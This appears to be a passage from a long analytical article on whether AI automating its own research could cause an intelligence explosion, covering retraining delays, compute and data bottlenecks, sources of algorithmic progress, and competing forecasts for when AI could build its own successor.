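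In the 30-day version, which falls between these cases, retraining roughly doubles the total time instead of tripling it. Davidson thinks the spreadsheet is more realistic if full automation comes suddenly, and the first calculation if it comes gradually.

Automation has been gradual so far, which makes the smaller delay more likely. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with people still doing much of the research. Gradual automation gives developers time to shorten their training runs, but they would still have to choose to do so.

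### How long training runs take

Until recently, training runs were getting longer. Epoch AI estimates from 38 leading language models that training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Davidson put a leading run at about three months in March 2025, which would grow to about five months by late 2026 at Epoch AI's rate. Epoch AI also projects that runs will reach 8.6 months around May 2027, which would imply about seven months in late 2026.

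These are extrapolations, and recent models' release dates can't replace them. The three unreleased Anthropic models that METR examined finished training within a few months of one another, but their runs could have overlapped or started from the same base model. If leading runs now last five months or more, Davidson's 100-day starting point is too short and his spreadsheet probably understates the delay.

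There is an economic reason to expect shorter runs if research speeds up. A developer who wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or wait for better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* shows that the best length is 1 ÷ *g*, where *g* is how fast the computing available to a run improves. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year and chips giving 1.35 times as much computing per dollar,

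1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

If algorithms improved ninefold a year, the best length for a training run would fall to 4.8 months. If they became twice as efficient every month, as in Davidson's spreadsheet, it would be about six weeks.

Companies may not follow this rule. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* finds that past runs exceeded only the shortest of the model's upper limits on length, but that the data don't support the model's account of how developers choose a length. According to Epoch AI, longer training has contributed about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. A company that chose shorter runs would need more chips or better algorithms to keep improving its models as quickly.

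There is also a technical limit on how quickly training can finish, because each step starts from the weights that the last one produced. A developer can divide the work within a step among many chips but can't run the steps all at once. Suppose a run has 100,000 steps of 20 seconds each, or about 23 days. If the chips need at least five seconds per step to exchange their results, the run can't take less than about six days, however many chips the developer adds. Using more data in each step reduces the number of steps needed, but past a certain point the extra data helps very little.

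Only some more efficient algorithms would get around this limit. An algorithm that needs half as many steps halves the training time, but one that does the same number of steps with less arithmetic saves little time if the chips already spend most of each step communicating. Davidson assumes that training can be parallel enough, and says retraining could slow an explosion much more if it can't.

### A delay that can't shrink to zero

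If training runs have any minimum length, capability can't become infinite in finite time. Ord (2026) shows this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* using the "generation time", the time it takes to go once around the loop. If every generation takes six months, there are ten in five years. Each model is a finite improvement on the last, however large, and ten finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one.

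The generation time can matter more than the size of the gains. Suppose each model adds the same ten points to a score, but the first generation takes six months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The total time never reaches a year, however many generations there are, so the score would rise without limit within that year. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when the generation time couldn't get any shorter.

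This doesn't mean that progress would be slow. Ord shows that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite in finite time. His simplest example is

rate of change of *A* = *A* × log *A*

If *A* starts at 2, it grows to about 7 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. It eventually overtakes any exponential curve but remains finite at every date.

Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed delay *D* between a discovery and its use. In their model, any delay prevents infinite capability. If the return to research, *r*, is above 1, the logarithm of capability is eventually multiplied by *r* in each period of length *D*. With their illustrative *r* of 1.386 and a six-month delay, the logarithm would double about every 13 months. A system that had gone through ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, would reach twenty doublings,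 a millionfold improvement, about 13 months later. With a one-month delay, the same improvement would take about two months.

A minimum training time rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict mathematical sense, but not in the ordinary sense of very fast, accelerating progress. In practice, it matters more whether the shortest possible cycle is a week or half a year.

### Research during a training run

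Developers keep doing research while a model trains. Davidson notes that his first calculation instead puts the two steps one after the other. In the example with nine months of research and three of training, a company that did both at once could release a model every nine months instead of every 12. The spreadsheet already has research and training running side by side.

Overlap produces models more often, but a discovery still has to wait before it can help with research. If three-month runs follow one another without a break, a new architecture waits an average of a month and a half for the next run to start, then three months for it to finish, for a total of four and a half months. Starting a second run halfway through the first would shorten the wait, but each run would get only part of the compute.

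Some discoveries don't have to wait for the next training run. Engineers can install faster training code or change the data partway through a run, but they can't easily replace the architecture. The delay is therefore longest for changes that most need a new base model, such as a new architecture.

Meanwhile, the existing model can still get a better harness, more post-training or more efficient inference. Davidson says that large gains of this kind could allow very fast progress without retraining from scratch, but he leaves them out of his estimate of the delay. The earlier experiments with harnesses and weight edits suggest that such gains shrink once a system has fixed the easy faults, so they would probably be more useful for making progress between base models than as a substitute for new ones.

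In Burtsev's model, the delay from retraining limits how fast gains can grow, so it matters more as research gets faster. He adds that other limits may apply sooner, such as how much research can happen in parallel and how hard it is to coordinate.

### Building on an existing model

A developer can also save time through continued pretraining, which means training an existing base model on more data, usually with a new mix of sources, instead of starting from random weights. *Reuse, Don't Retrain* (Parmar, Satheesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a recipe for this, developed at Nvidia and tested on a model with 15 billion weights. The recipe improved average accuracy by 9 per cent over continued training on the original data. This shows that the choice of data and learning rates matters, but not that reusing a model works as well as training a new one.

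Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, studied what happens when the old model has already trained for a long time. In more than 450 runs, they trained small base models for different lengths of time, then continued with code or maths data, or enlarged the models and trained them further. Their results fit the equation

*L* = *A* × *D*₁^(−α₁) × *D*₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log *D*₁) + *E*

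*L* is the model's final prediction error, *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the amounts of training data in the first and second stages, and *E* is the error that no amount of data can remove. The other letters are positive constants.

More first-stage training lowers the error at the start of the second stage, but it brings the exponent on *D*₂ closer to zero, which makes new data less useful. For example, if that exponent goes from −0.10 to −0.08, ten times as much new data removes 17 per cent of the avoidable error rather than 21 per cent. Heavily trained models also had larger gradients in the second stage, which Liew and Kato interpret as a sign that these models were harder to optimise. Mixing in a quarter of the old data, a common remedy for forgetting, didn't remove the effect.

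The problem was worse for enlarged models. Liew and Kato either copied existing layers to make a model deeper or added new units to make it wider. A widened model can start out computing exactly what the smaller one did, so it begins with the same abilities. When they copied layers to double a model from 0.5 to 1 billion weights, it did better than a new model of the same size early in training, but the new model later overtook it, even though the comparison left out the computation used to train the smaller model.

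Reuse therefore saves the most time when the second stage is short. A loop that kept building on one line of models might produce several quick generations, then need to retrain from scratch to keep improving. The largest models in these experiments had about a billion weights, so the point at which retraining from scratch becomes the better option could be very different for a leading model. Reuse also limits how much the design can change. A developer can turn an ordinary network into a mixture of experts, but Liew and colleagues found a similar loss of efficiency in that case.

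Distillation allows a complete change of architecture because the new model copies the old model's outputs, not its weights. It learns to match the probabilities the old model gives to each possible next fragment of text. These probabilities carry more information than the single fragment that actually came next, so the new model may need fewer examples.

The new model still starts from random weights, so distillation can shorten a training run but not remove it. Running the teacher also takes compute, about a third as much as training a new model of the same size on the same text. A student can also learn the teacher's mistakes, and it needs other data or training to go beyond what the teacher knows. Developers often distil a large model into a smaller one, but a self-improving loop needs the new model to be better than its teacher. If distillation could cut the first run from 100 days to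 30 without making the model worse, the middle case in Davidson's spreadsheet would take 10 months instead of 16.

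## Could shortages of compute or data stop the loop?

A shortage of compute could stop the loop from speeding up, but the evidence on how heavily research depends on compute is contradictory. A shortage of data seems more likely to slow the loop than to stop it.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, ask how much faster AI would improve if a million AI systems, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. Even these systems would need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory's chips can run 1,000 experiments a week, a million researchers will produce far more ideas than a hundred would, but the laboratory can still test only 1,000 of them a week. The researchers could partly make up for this by choosing better experiments, learning more from each one or using smaller models. The dispute is over how much of the chip shortage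 these methods could offset.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

*F* is research effort, *K* is experimental compute (computing power spent on research trials) and *L* is labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one limits what the other can achieve. If σ is 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1−γ).

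The table shows how research effort changes as labour grows and compute stays the same. Labour, compute and research effort all start at 1, and γ is one half.

| σ | Relationship | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Substitutes | 266 | About 250,000 | None |
| 1 | Borderline | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | Weak complements | 10 | 24 | 32 |
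| 0.5 | Strong complements | 2 | 2 | 2 |

When σ is 0.5, for example, the formula becomes *F* = 2 ÷ (1/*K* + 1/*L*). As *L* grows, 1/*L* shrinks towards zero and *F* approaches a limit of 2*K*. The row for weak complements matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which unlimited AI labour makes software progress about 30 times faster. Progress can therefore speed up a great deal before a compute bottleneck stops the acceleration.

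A return to research above 1 is enough to keep a fully automated loop speeding up only if labour and compute are substitutes. In the borderline case between substitutes and complements, the return has to be multiplied by labour's weight. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of research spending goes on compute, which would make labour's weight about a third and bring all their estimates of the return below 1. If labour and compute are complements, research effort eventually stops growing. Progress could then keep speeding up only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a fixed team of humans could also cause an explosion.

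### Opposite answers from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. It uses 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to staff. If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using four times as much compute per employee, σ is 2. If they use only 1.4 times as much, σ is 0.5.

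When Whitfill and Wu measured compute by the number of calculations it could perform, they estimated σ at 2.58, so labour could largely replace compute. They then assumed that useful experiments must grow with the leading models, and measured compute by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. Each calculation had become cheaper, but models had grown so much that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

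Neither answer is reliable. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, just on the complements side of the threshold. The near-frontier estimate has a deeper problem, because they had no yearly figures for research compute and assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Under that assumption, every company could run the same number of near-frontier experiments in every year, so the data can't show companies substituting between experiments and staff. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed.

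Past growth is rough evidence against the claim that labour and raw compute are strong complements. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while staff numbers at leading laboratories have recently grown two- to threefold. If the claim were true, a shortage of researchers should have made extra chips nearly useless by now. The evidence against the near-frontier version of the claim is weaker, because the experiments grew too.

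Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. But this doesn't help much if researchers have to test ideas near the size of the leading models. An algorithm that doubles the efficiency of experiments also doubles the efficiency of the leading training run, so the same chips can still run only the same number of near-frontier experiments. AI researchers could get around this limit by getting better at predicting large-scale results from small trials. If a trial a thousandth of the size became as informative, the lab could run a thousand times as many.

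### Where the research compute goes

Final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, use a small part of research compute. Epoch AI estimates that they accounted for about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. The rest went on work such as experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai after both had listed on the stock market.

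MiniMax and Z.ai spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, even though they can copy ideas that richer companies have already tested. This suggests that experimental compute is hard to do without. The companies found these experiments worth buying, but better researchers might not need as many. If better judgement let a laboratory get the same findings from half the experiments, the effect would be like doubling its experimental compute.

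The estimate for OpenAI is also far from Whitfill and Wu's assumption that research uses a third as much compute as training. In Epoch AI's figures, research used nine times as much compute as the final training runs. Part of the difference may be that exploratory training runs can be counted as either research or training.

### Experiments that would give a better answer

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have learned most of what they can from theory and historical data, and should run experiments instead. To measure the compute bottleneck, a company could randomly give some researchers larger computing budgets than others and compare what they discover. It could also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Finally, researchers could train models with different combinations of algorithms and data to find out which contributed more to past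 progress.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiment among the evidence they wanted. They suggested running it with AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected 10 per cent more progress from doubling staff and 60 per cent from doubling compute, their answers would suggest that compute was the bottleneck, though they would only be opinions.

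Researchers have made more progress on the other two proposals, but their experiments used small models. Ho and Whitfill note that testing an idea at the largest scale takes as much compute as a leading training run.

### Algorithms that only pay off at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the measured progress in algorithms depends on having a lot of compute. The team set out to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same prediction error.

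Most of the components saved less than half the compute, and the savings overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Adding published estimates for untested components still left the total below 100-fold for small models.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes, with up to 29 million weights. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

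Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the compute that leading models used in 2023 and found a total gain of 3,360-fold. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers accounted for 352-fold. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data, added a further 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally, these two changes made up 88 per cent of the total.

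These figures are extrapolated far beyond the models tested, so small errors in the slope of the trend could change them a lot. Better settings might also have helped the LSTMs, which researchers have studied much less at large scale. The study covers pretraining up to 2023, so it doesn't show whether reasoning models or recent reinforcement learning depend on scale in the same way.

If the finding holds, historical growth in efficiency overstates what a loop with fixed compute could achieve. Suppose a new architecture is ten times as efficient as the old one at today's compute, and 20 times as efficient at ten times that amount. A company that increases its compute tenfold will double its efficiency gain without discovering anything else, while a company whose compute stays fixed will get only the tenfold gain.

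The choice of baseline can hide this effect. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of Transformers that all use a mixture of experts and differ only in training compute. The models' efficiency grows by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what would follow if algorithms had improved only half as fast with training compute held constant. The return to research would also halve, so an estimate of 1.4 would fall to 0.7. Forethought concludes that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

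Fixed compute could also make such algorithms harder to find, because testing on small models tends to rule them out. Replacing researchers with AI wouldn't solve this problem unless the AI could recognise these algorithms without testing them at scale.

### Would researchers find different algorithms?

In an appendix to their paper, Cunningham and colleagues accept that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs. They give an extreme case, in which capability *C* depends on algorithmic efficiency *A* and training compute *T* as follows:

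*C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* to a million adds nothing more, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithm.

But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because compute was growing. Companies had little reason to look for ways to do more with a fixed number of chips when they expected to have several times as many the following year. Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that people research what they expect to be useful. If compute stopped growing, researchers or AI systems could look for algorithms that made better use of small runs, as some university labs already do.

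The NanoGPT contest gives this reply some support, since its contestants achieved all their speed-ups on a fixed set of eight chips. Cunningham and colleagues also report that better algorithms made training a model to the level of GPT-2 about 700 times faster between 2019 and 2026. But in both examples people reached an old target faster, while a self-improving loop would have to keep reaching new ones with the same chips. Nobody has shown that a deliberate search at fixed compute would match the pace of progress made while compute was growing.

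### How much of the progress came from data

Data could limit the loop even if compute didn't. Forecasters often divide AI progress into growth in compute and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that this label is misleading because most of what it covers is better data. If he is right, forecasters who extrapolate from past algorithmic progress are assuming that data will keep improving at the same pace.

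In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment much like the third one Ho and Whitfill proposed. They trained small models using combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest computing budget, the newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two effects were mostly independent.

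The balance may be different for leading models. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a larger one can learn from more varied material. Heavy filtering can also leave so little text that the developer has to repeat it many times. Patel and Han add that the main benefit of better architectures and optimisers may have been to make very large training runs possible, which their small runs couldn't measure. Gundlach and colleagues give data less credit, partly because most of the older web datasets they discuss differ in efficiency by at most a factor of three.

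Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment are different selections from the same archive of web pages. Better filtering of a fixed archive will eventually stop producing gains. Until then, AI may be well suited to finding better filters. An agent can propose a filter, train a small model on the filtered text and compare scores, with much less guesswork than inventing an architecture.

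### Can AI supply better data?

AI systems can also create training environments, the sets of tasks and automatic checks used in reinforcement learning. It is often easier to set a difficult problem and check the answer than to solve it, so an AI system that built harder environments could help train a more capable successor, even if no human had solved the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could help design such environments, but say people are only beginning to learn how to build better ones.

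Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it passes the level of human experts. Until then, developers can filter existing text, pay specialists for demonstrations or turn human-made software into tasks. Beyond that level, AI has to construct better examples itself, which takes more thought and more compute. Forethought argues that this slows every step by about the same proportion, so the loop can still speed up. For example, if three generations of AI would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, making each take 50 per cent longer gives 18, 12 and 8 months, and each generation still takes less time than the one before.

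That argument depends on the penalty staying constant. If the penalty instead grows, multiplying the first generation's time by 1.5, the second's by 2.25 and the third's by about 3.4, each generation takes 18 months and the acceleration disappears. The penalty could grow this way if each generation's work were harder to check than the last.

A new architecture creates another data problem. Today's models have learned a lot about Transformers from the many papers, tutorials and programs people have written about them. If an AI system invented a replacement, the next model would have almost nothing to learn from, so it could be worse at improving the new architecture than its predecessor was at improving the old one. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". AI could write many worked examples to fill the gap, but that would take compute, and models often learn less from synthetic data than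 from human writing.

Forethought would be surprised if data limits made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident that data limits won't delay the step before that, the full automation of AI research, because little existing data demonstrates good research judgement. Companies might have to record researchers at work or build training environments for many kinds of research tasks.

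### Chips, power and money

Compute has kept growing so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, research effort could still grow as fast as experimental compute, but adding AI researchers couldn't make it grow faster.

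Keeping up that growth will be difficult. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building capacity faster would require dramatic economic changes. If spending doubled each year from $1 trillion, it would reach $8 trillion after three years, about a quarter of what the US economy now produces annually. Cheaper chips would reduce the spending needed, but shortages could raise prices.

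A single laboratory has more room to grow than the industry as a whole, because companies outside the frontier probably use most AI compute. The laboratory could buy or rent some of that capacity without waiting for new factories. SpaceX already rents compute to Anthropic and Google. But a laboratory can expand its share this way only until little of that capacity is left.

Power and construction also cause delays. A million chips that each need 1.4 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, would use 1.4 gigawatts, more than a typical nuclear reactor produces. Local opposition can also stop a project that has money and chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

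AI has improved parts of AI chips that people designed. Google has used AlphaChip, a reinforcement-learning system, to arrange components on several generations of the chips that train its models. AlphaEvolve also simplified an arithmetic circuit for a later chip, although ordinary design software found the same saving. Even if AI designed a whole chip, companies would still have to manufacture it and install it in data centres, so a hardware improvement takes far longer to affect the loop than a change to training code.

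## Why do some forecasters think the full loop is near, and others not?

Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research by 2027 or 2028 think that most of this research is engineering, and that AI will soon be able to do the rest. Most sceptics accept that AI is quickly getting better at engineering, but they doubt that success on well-defined tasks carries over to real research, or that AI can supply the ideas, hardware and testing that better models need. Some of the dispute is only about what "recursive self-improvement" means.

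### The argument for nearness

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives one of the fullest versions of the case. With a few additions from other forecasters, it has four premises:

1. AI research is mostly engineering.
2. AI can do engineering tasks of growing length.
3. AI can learn the judgement that the rest of the work requires, or make up for it by running many trials.
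4. Each new model helps to make the next one.

If the first three are true, AI will be able to do all AI research. The fourth creates a loop, but progress keeps speeding up only if each model's help outweighs the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

On the first premise, Clark thinks AI research is mostly like building with Lego rather than discovering general relativity. Researchers take a system that works, make some part of it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. He names the Transformer and the mixture of experts as rare exceptions. This plausibly describes how researchers spend their time, but rare ideas can account for much of the progress. The largest single gain in efficiency that Gundlach and colleagues found, for example, came from the move to early Transformers. An AI system could therefore do nearly all the daily work and still fail to discover the next change of that size.

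The second premise has the most evidence. On CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce a scientific paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks was about 21.5 per cent in September 2024. Fifteen months later, Opus 4.5 reached 95.5 per cent. Clark also cites METR's time horizons, which measure tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In 2022, the best models had even odds of completing a task that takes a person about 30 seconds. By early 2026, they had even odds on a task that takes about 12 hours. Much of a researcher's work, such as cleaning data and launching experiments, consists of tasks that take a few hours.

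But researchers can only benchmark tasks whose results they can score, and those are also the tasks developers can most easily train models on. Clark acknowledges this about one of his own examples, writing fast code for chips. Scores on such tasks could therefore rise much faster than models' overall ability to do research.

The third premise is the least certain. Anthropic compares Claude's progress to an employee's career. A junior employee fixes a fault that someone else has described, a more experienced one works out how to reach a goal, and a senior one decides which problems are worth solving. Anthropic sees this last ability as what separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor.

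Some early signs suggest that AI can learn this kind of judgement. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which AI sometimes predicted better than human experts which research ideas would succeed. It also cites an automated system that came up with an idea, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop. But choosing the direction of a laboratory's next base model is a much bigger decision, and its results take months to arrive.

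Running many trials can replace good judgement when each trial takes little time and compute, as in Karpathy's five-minute experiments. It works less well for ideas that researchers can test only at close to full scale.

Clark thinks AI can't yet invent radical new ideas. He expects it to improve itself without them, though more slowly. The standard example of machine creativity is still Move 37, a surprising move that DeepMind's AlphaGo made in a 2016 match, and Clark counts the lack of a more impressive example slightly against his case.

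That was in May, and AI has since advanced quickly in mathematics. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's mathematicians claimed in November to have used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. If the proof holds up, it will be hard to argue that AI only recombines known ideas. The proof would still be weaker evidence of AI's ability to do AI research, because nobody can check a research plan line by line as mathematicians check a proof.

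On the fourth premise, Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. Using returns to research of 1.2 to 1.9, they calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, provided returns stay in that range and nothing else slows progress. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. They think AI does not yet help enough to start an explosion.

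### What each forecast predicts

Clark puts the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, meaning a system powerful enough to plausibly build its own successor without help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, he put the chance by 2027 at 30 per cent. The forecast concerns what a system could do, so it could come true while companies kept people in charge. It also doesn't cover how fast progress would be afterwards. Clark expects the first examples in smaller models, because frontier models are far more expensive and take many people's work.

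OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes it as a system that works under human supervision, so the company could meet its target without Clark's event happening. The date is also a goal, not a forecast. Chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that OpenAI might completely fail to reach it, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră*.

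As evidence of progress, OpenAI reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of their own. This measures how long agents run, not what they achieve, and OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't keep pace with such figures. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. That could mean people still make the important decisions, though stating a decision also takes far fewer words than writing a program.

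Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Clark and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They write that "some tentative extrapolations" suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to do research projects that take months. An AI system that could carry out such a project might still be unable to choose which project to do. Chan and colleagues treat full automation within the next few years as a possibility to take seriously, but don't give it a probability.

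The most aggressive of these forecasts comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. AI meets their definition if a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

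In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

| Source | Event | Date | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A system that could build its own successor without people | At least 60% by the end of 2028 | Public benchmarks and products |
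| OpenAI | An AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028 | Company plan |
| Chan and colleagues | AI does research projects that take months | Mid-2028, tentatively | Recent trends |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI researchers alone are worth more than the best people without AI | Probably 2027 | METR's review of Anthropic and other trends |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | His reading of the same evidence |

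### How AI Futures arrived at 2027

METR's review of Anthropic influenced AI Futures more than any other evidence. Lifland and colleagues use it to calculate that AI is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They then estimate in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive.

| What the method uses | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
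| Growth in how much each ECI point adds to research | July or December 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Employees' estimates of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures' own model, limited to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic and its staff. If METR's figures are too high, several of the dates are too early. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the total speed-up were only 1.3 times. If AI caused 80 per cent of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.24 times the old one, not 1.7 times.

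The February estimate is the most fragile. In August, even the fastest version of AI Futures' model gave a less than 4 per cent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The new estimate keeps only the runs in which this happened, so it depends on how the model behaves in cases that had a very low probability in the model.

Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose a forecaster trusted the model's 4 per cent probability that the speed-up was real, and METR's evidence was five times as likely to appear if it was real as if it wasn't. The probability would rise only to about 17 per cent. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was wrong, which is reasonable, but they haven't settled on what was wrong with it.

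Their forecasts have moved a long way, both later and earlier. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of an intelligence explosion, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were later. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Lifland's median for AI that outperforms experts at almost everything then moved later, to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November. A year later, the group thought such AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2028.

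Some of these changes came from revising how capable AI would need to be. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would first need to complete three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time, but he reduced this to one-year tasks after seeing Opus 4.6. If time horizons double every four months, as he estimated, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. By August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted that any particular time horizon would mark the point at which AI could replace programmers.

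### Do real tasks look like the benchmarks?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts rely too much on benchmarks. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI succeeds at tasks that their own staff give it. From this data, Naam estimates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extending METR's benchmark trend would give about six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

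Part of this gap could come from how people measure the time a task takes. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the system may be up to ten times as fast. If the full tenfold difference applied, AI would be only three or four times worse on real tasks than the trend suggests. With a doubling time of four months, AI's performance on real tasks would be seven or eight months behind the trend.

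That comparison assumes that AI improves equally fast on both kinds of task. Naam says the gap is widening, because the length of real tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but a widening gap is a more serious problem than a large one for the argument that the full loop is near. However, AI can speed up research even if it succeeds less than 80 per cent of the time, as long as people notice its failures quickly.

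OpenAI's own results in November were also more modest than METR's. On an index similar to the one METR used at Anthropic, OpenAI found only a small increase in how fast its models were improving, according to Mother Jones. Its researchers still found AI help valuable, and many employees used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day.

Anthropic may be getting more out of AI than OpenAI is. Naam instead attributes much of the acceleration visible in Anthropic's public models to the company catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much AI contributed. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but spending on staff and experiments could still have grown faster.

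### Ideas, hardware and people

John Thickstun objects that AI has brought minor gains but no creative leaps in AI research. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, told the Associated Press that companies are now much closer to such leaps. He pointed to Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing a growing share of the research. But the charts measure how much of the work AI does, not whether the discoveries are getting bigger. Companies may have made discoveries that they haven't disclosed.

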